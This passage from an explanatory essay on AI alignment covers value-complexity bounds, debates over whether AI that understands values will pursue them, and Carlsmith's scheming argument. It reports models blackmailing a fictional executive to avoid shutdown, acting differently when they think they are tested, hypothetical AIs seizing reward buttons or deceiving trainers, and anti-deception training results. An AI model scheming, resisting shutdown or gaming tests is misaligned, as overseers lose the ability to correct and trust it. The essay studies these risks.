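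The bound is small when the number of tasks, M, and the number of agents, N, are small. If we ignore the unknown constant, two agents who want to agree to within 0.01 on 1,000 tasks need about 27,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. A million tasks would take 3.3 megabytes. The bound becomes impractically large only if M or N is enormous. If each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts had its own objective, M would be 2¹⁰⁰. If 8 billion people all had to agree with each other on 1,000 tasks, the total would be about 4 × 10²³ bits.

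Nayebi proves stronger bounds for narrower classes of protocol. In one class, each bit of a message can change the probability of what an agent would say by at most a constant factor, and the agents first settle on common beliefs in a particular way. They then need on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. D can be huge, since 100 yes-or-no facts already allow 2¹⁰⁰ states. In this class, a single task may be enough to make agreement impractical.

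He also considers agents with limited computing power, who have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two such agents with one task, very loose standards of agreement and the same starting beliefs, his formula gives an upper limit on the number of steps that has more than 10¹³ digits. This limit applies to one particular method, and a better method could be much faster. His lower bound for sampling is more informative. If two agents differ only about a state with a tiny probability, they may need to draw about as many samples as it takes for that state to turn up. A goal that goes wrong only in rare situations is hard to detect for the same reason.

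Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should settle on a small set of objectives. The proof supports this if human values consist of a vast number of separate objectives. But the number of objectives, M, depends on how one divides them up, and combining them all into a single objective for how good an outcome is would make M equal to 1. Human values are also related to one another, so they aren't a worst case. A person who learns how a friend feels about lying at work can guess a good deal about how the friend feels about lying at home. If values had only a few underlying dimensions, agreement on a few well-chosen questions might settle most of the others.

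Agreement in the model also differs from alignment in that the agents only have to end up with similar expectations. The theorem doesn't require the AI to move towards the humans, so an AI that talked people out of their opinions would satisfy the definition equally well.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five objectives: deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for doing the task. Earlier objectives take strict priority over later ones. With M = 5, two agents and ε = 0.01, the general bound is only about 130 bits. "Low impact" could still be hard to define, so the low bound doesn't mean that the objectives have short descriptions. The objectives are meant to keep an AI correctable while people work out the rest, not to specify human values.

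### Whether pretraining pays in advance

In an online discussion of Nayebi's results, a commenter suggested that pretraining might remove most of the need for guidance. Even if human values are very large, complex and fragile, a model with the correct pointer might be able to deduce almost all of them from its pretraining data, so people would only have to supply the pointer.

The reply was that a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities. The index works only if someone resolves the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter agreed that this was obviously true but said some bits are much easier to get than others. A training set of 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, contains about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store.

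That figure is probably too high. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, the text would contain closer to 10¹⁴ bits of information. The commenter's point still holds, because a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each can store only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Dearnaley's low estimate for the information an AI needs about humans is 8 × 10⁸ bits, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10¹⁴ bits in the text.

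The reply is right that the information has to come from somewhere, as the inequality for conditional complexity also implies, but that doesn't mean people must supply all of it again after pretraining. Nayebi's lower bound shows that agreement takes a lot of communication from some starting beliefs. A model trained on most of what people have written doesn't start with those beliefs, and settling its remaining disagreements with people may take far less communication.

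The remaining pointer could be very short, perhaps 20 bits to choose among a million equally likely goals. But to choose the right 20 bits, people have to find out which goal each index refers to and how it differs from similar goals, which may involve judging a great many cases. If the pretraining text fits two goals equally well, such as what people want and what they say they want, more text of the same kind won't distinguish between them. People who can recognise a case where the two goals differ have to supply the missing bits.

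## Whether a system that understands values will pursue them

An AI could have a short, accurate description of human values and use it only to predict what people will do. People argued about whether such an AI would also pursue those values long before computers could discuss ethics.

### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In 2012, Gary Marcus warned in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such scenarios incoherent because the AI would have to be so intelligent that nobody could stop it, yet believe that kindness to people might mean violently forcing something on them. He says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this.

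Bill Hibbard raised a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard replied that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that an AI's code determines what it wants, including whether it wants to correct its programmer's mistakes.

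Loosemore points out that, without any ghost in the machine, another part of the program could compare the AI's plans with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had recommended such a check, but worried that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must consult the programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

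Loosemore blames these scenarios on an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which an AI can't consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions may be wrong. A superintelligence would know that its probabilities contain errors and that it must cut its searches short, so the doctrine would contradict what it knows about itself. He expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself. The new design would resemble a brain, in which many weak constraints influence each decision and no single goal statement can cause a disaster.

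A reply in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* identifies the gap in this argument, which is that an AI can allow for errors in its logic without treating its goal as a possible mistake. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble some sample as closely as possible, the programmers' protests give it accurate information about the programmers but don't show that it has miscalculated. It would redesign itself to suit them only if it already wanted to do what they meant.

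Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the same point in an essay that *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* quotes. He considers telling an AI to drop its original values once it is smart enough to understand better ones. A programmer has to code that instruction, and one who doesn't understand "better" well will code it poorly. Once the AI is smarter, it may understand the error perfectly and still act on the code.

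### Are values harder than other concepts?

Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, accepts half of Loosemore's argument, agreeing that an AI that took "make people happy" to mean "attach a dopamine drip" would have already failed far easier tests. For example, it might have written a sonnet when told to put a red block on a green one. Very few concepts can be fully expressed in a short English sentence, so the difficulty of understanding happiness is one case of the difficulty of building an AI that understands anything.

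Sotala separates two claims that he thinks an earlier MIRI paper conflated. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without hostility because it doesn't care about something they need, as builders pave over an ants' nest. He expects most people to agree with that. The Difficulty Thesis is that even careful engineers who try to give an AI sophisticated, beneficial goals may fail. He once supported a strong version of it, based on the complexity and fragility of value. But he then saw that learning algorithms given simple tasks, such as judging whether English sentences are valid, develop a detailed picture of the world as a side effect. He now defends only a weak version, in which human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts.

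His main reason is that values may have many degrees of freedom. An AI could behave well in every test and still extend its values to new situations in ways that most people would reject. Sotala suggests three possible causes:

- **Missing empathy.** He once met someone high on the psychopathy spectrum who had long believed that people cried as a deliberate strategy to win sympathy. The person was socially successful, even charismatic, and discovered the truth only when a partner was in tears over a real injury.
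- **Enforcement.** Many people may behave decently because others hold them to account. An AI could similarly learn good conduct as the sensible policy for a machine under supervision, and drop it once the supervision ends.
- **Different needs.** People's enjoyment of meat slows the spread of concern for animals. An AI doesn't eat, so its views on animals could change much faster than ours.

The anecdote about empathy is only one person's account of themselves, but it is a good example of right behaviour with a wrong theory of other people. A superintelligence would eventually correct the theory. Sotala worries that it might do so after it had settled on other values, and then use its better understanding to deceive us. Enforcement is harder to deal with, because an AI shouldn't treat every rule as valuable in itself. Property law had to change when aeroplanes arrived, and an AI that valued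 the old rules for their own sake would have resisted the change.

Ben Goertzel, whom Sotala quotes, proposed nearly the opposite. In his view, an AI will very likely end up with human values if people teach it those values consistently as it grows from below human level to human level, and if it has little computing power beyond what its tasks require. The limit on computing power leaves the AI little room for a hidden agenda. But Goertzel's claim covers AI only up to human-level intelligence, and the degrees of freedom matter most above that level.

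### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

Both sides have cited language models as evidence. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was already good at what MIRI had called value identification, which means distinguishing valuable outcomes from worthless ones in a form that people can use. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a reasonable judgement of it, close to an average person's. He predicts in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that people will soon be able to use a successor to GPT-4 as an adequate "human value function", meaning one that judges outcomes about as well as a human does.

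He says that MIRI never doubted a superintelligence would understand people, and that GPT-4 may not care about human values. He claims that MIRI expected two problems, writing an accurate objective and making an AI pursue it, and that the first now looks easier than MIRI had suggested.

The record gives Barnett a fair amount of support. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares also warned that a formal specification could match human intentions poorly. But he has since pointed to a different sentence in an abstract of that paper, saying that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on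 them. MIRI seems to have worried about both problems, and its members now disagree with Barnett about which one they emphasised.

The timing matters more than who said what. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected computers to understand ordinary language only just before they became dangerous, which would have been too late to be useful. Bensinger has confirmed that he and Yudkowsky did not expect abilities like those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. One commenter says that in 2007 it seemed that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a convenient form, and that it would already have killed everyone by then, whereas GPT-4 could do a rough version of the job and was not a threat. This is a gain because people can consult such a model while they still control how its successors are trained.

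### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. He considers prediction straightforward in principle, unlike shaping preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The finished machine might well include the bearings, but improving them is no reason to expect it to work.

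Bensinger answered Barnett's quotations in detail because he thought that just repeating MIRI's past views would not persuade anyone. Another defender of MIRI's view said that beliefs differ from preferences because reality "bites back" at false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will get chemistry wrong, and the same flaw will probably cause mistakes in economics, but an AI that doesn't care about people can be excellent at both. Acquiring half of human values also doesn't put an AI under any pressure to acquire the rest.

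A critic objected that training can correct an AI on whatever its designers choose. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then training penalizes bad conduct as much as bad chemistry, and it can correct subtler mistakes as they appear. For instance, a model that learns never to lie will be penalized until it learns that lying to a murderer is acceptable. The objection is right about behaviour. But the defender answered that an AI which wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its trainers will help it do so, receives no penalty. Training can therefore correct an AI's conduct without changing its goal.

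Soares doubted that GPT-4's judgements were the right thing for an AI to pursue. He said he had predicted in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. He thought the real test was whether a concept of goodness holds up when a powerful AI pursues it as hard as possible. He expected GPT-4's concept to fail, and thought most humans could not directly state an adequate one either.

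Suppose a model misjudges one outcome in 10,000. Someone who checks 100 outcomes at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. A superintelligence that searches a million outcomes for the highest score will come across about 100 misjudged ones, and if any of those has the top score, it will choose that one. So the model could give excellent advice and still be dangerous for a superintelligence to optimise. Barnett answers that demanding more than human-level judgement is a new standard, since Yudkowsky referred only to the judgements "you would make" in his essay on wishes. That is a reasonable complaint about the history, but it doesn't make the model any safer to optimise.

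### The May 2024 note

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to that essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He said the essay's point was the algorithmic complexity of those values. That complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects how much a designer has to get an AI to want, but it does not affect what a superintelligence can predict.

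Barnett answered that he had never read the essay that way. He asked readers to suppose they had a legible function that reliably rates how good any state of the world is. Making an AI care about something complicated would then become the easier problem of making it care about that function. Because a reference to the function is short, the complexity of value would no longer add much to the difficulty.

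Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI's motives, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI can experiment to find out what controls the button, and it will discover that drugging the person works, as does building a robot to seize the button. He added that even a perfect function would not change the complexity of what has to go inside the AI. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one and because simpler tools can help people check.

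Other participants argued about whether it matters that a reference is short. One noted that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a language model could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning from the inside, whereas a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context.

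A third participant made up a story about growing meat from cow cells. Alice needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob gives her a computer program that scores any genome for suitability and says her target is now simple, because she only has to refer to the program. Alice replies that she still can't put the variants into a cell. Bob has made the target shorter to describe in a programming language, but the difficulty is in the process that makes the cells.

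The story is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a short reference to human values is enough. It is less fair to AI developers, who have a partial method for changing the cells. They can train a model on scores that another model gives its answers, which reliably changes its behavior. But this training may not change the model's goals, only how it behaves when it predicts that its answers will be scored.

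### When a short value concept would help

Some of this disagreement comes from using the complexity of value in two arguments. The first is that complicated values are hard to point to, which Barnett's function would answer. The second is that nobody knows how to steer an AI towards any particular goal, and a complicated goal is very unlikely to turn up by accident. A short reference to human values does not help with the second argument unless it is short in whatever "language" the training process uses to form goals. Soares's concept-language criterion, which is whether value is simple in the AI's own concepts, comes close to this condition.

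A commenter objected that the second argument hardly depends on values being complex. If a goal takes N bits to specify and nobody can influence the result, the chance of getting it is about 2⁻ᴺ. For a 50-bit goal, that is less than one in 10¹⁵. Even if a description of human values were cut from 800 million bits to 50, there would be no realistic chance of getting them by luck.

The reduction matters much more if people have partial control. Suppose that training lets them fix 40 bits of an AI's goal and leaves the rest to chance. If the goal they want takes 50 bits to describe, 10 bits are left to chance, and they have about a one in 1,000 chance of success. If it takes 800 million bits, fixing 40 makes no noticeable difference. If they can fix 50 bits, they always succeed with the short description but still have almost no chance with the long one. So a short description helps most when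 people already have some control over the AI's goals, and it can't replace that control.

Training might also favour short descriptions even if nobody designs it to. A language model learns concepts such as kindness and harm during pretraining, to predict what people write. If later training rewards helpful behaviour, adjusting the model to act on those concepts may be a smaller change than building a new motive. The models that became broadly bad after narrow training suggest that this happens, though they came to act on a concept nobody wanted. The model also has concepts of winning approval and passing tests, which would be just as easy to train it to act on, and ruling those out requires a source of guidance bits.

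### What a saving is worth in a very large model

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a related argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate such a plan, so training could settle on the simplest of them. A model meant to have one specific goal must have that goal, however long its description. If training favours simplicity, it might therefore favour schemers.

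Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of how simple a model's algorithm is, its length when rewritten in a language like Python and the number of parameters the model itself needs for it. The second has a clearer connection to training, because a model that saves parameters on its goal could use them to perform better at its tasks. To estimate the possible saving, he supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵, and that any of them could serve as its goal. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so at one bit per parameter, even a goal that needed no label would save at most 50 parameters compared with an average one. In a model with a trillion parameters, that is one twenty-billionth of the total.

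He uses this to argue that simplicity is a weak reason to expect schemers, and the same arithmetic makes it a weak reason to expect good values. If human values had a 20-bit label and the worst rival had a 50-bit one, the advantage would be 30 parameters out of a trillion. Almost any other difference between the two, such as how often the model has to reason about its plans, could outweigh that.

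But if each extra bit halves a goal's starting weight, the same 30 bits give odds of a billion to one against it. The two calculations disagree because they make different assumptions about how strongly training favors short goals. If training favors them only because parameters are scarce, the effect should be weak when parameters are plentiful. Drake and Eberstadt report a result consistent with this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Their model misbehaved more often when they trained a small adapter on insecure code than when they updated all its parameters. The comparison covers only one model, so it is modest support for Carlsmith's view.

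His arithmetic also assumes that a goal is a label stored separately from the rest of the mind. Carlsmith himself doubts this. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. If goals are stored separately, the machine will improve his skill and leave his altruism unchanged. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the man will come to love well-stacked bricks and feel revulsion at badly stacked ones, because his tastes, habits of attention and skills are interconnected.

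Tangled goals make both hopes and fears less certain. A model that acts on human values would need suitable habits and reactions throughout, which could take far more than 50 bits to install. A schemer might not keep its secret goal through a long period of training. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out a further problem for the schemer. Once a model that wants paperclips behaves perfectly to get them later, nothing in training preserves that particular goal. Training could just as well change the goal to staples, which would motivate the same behaviour. By the same reasoning, good behaviour doesn't protect good values from change unless those values produce the behaviour.

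Some people think designers should aim for less than the whole of human values. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* agrees that even minor flaws could matter in an AI that pursues long-term goals with enormous power, but says designers should aim to build systems that follow instructions safely. For that purpose, the most important motive is to reject opportunities to go rogue. This target tolerates more error, because an AI with odd tastes can still refuse to seize control. Meeting it would not settle what the AI should do if people told it to reshape the world, but people could still correct their instructions.

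### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Developers have reported models that broke rules they could state. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic described tests of 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with its assigned goal, it sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive. Explicit instructions not to harm people or spread personal information made this less common but did not stop it. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the plan was unethical and violated its instructions, then went ahead to avoid being shut down.

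That is direct evidence that understanding a rule doesn't guarantee obedience. It is much weaker evidence of what the model wanted, because the scenario set the rule against a goal the model had also been given, and people who sincerely value honesty sometimes lie under pressure too. Written reasoning may not reveal why a model acted, and Anthropic had deliberately left the models few good alternatives. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. That difference is worrying for anyone who relies on tests, although a model's statements about whether a situation is real may not be reliable either.

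A second, more encouraging case comes from September 2025, when OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported training two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In tests, the share of cases in which the models secretly withheld or distorted important information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The rules were short but had a large effect, as one would expect if the models already understood deception and training only had to connect that understanding to their behaviour. However, some serious failures remained, and the trained models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Most of the improvement could therefore have come either from the models adopting the rules or from their suspecting that they were being tested.
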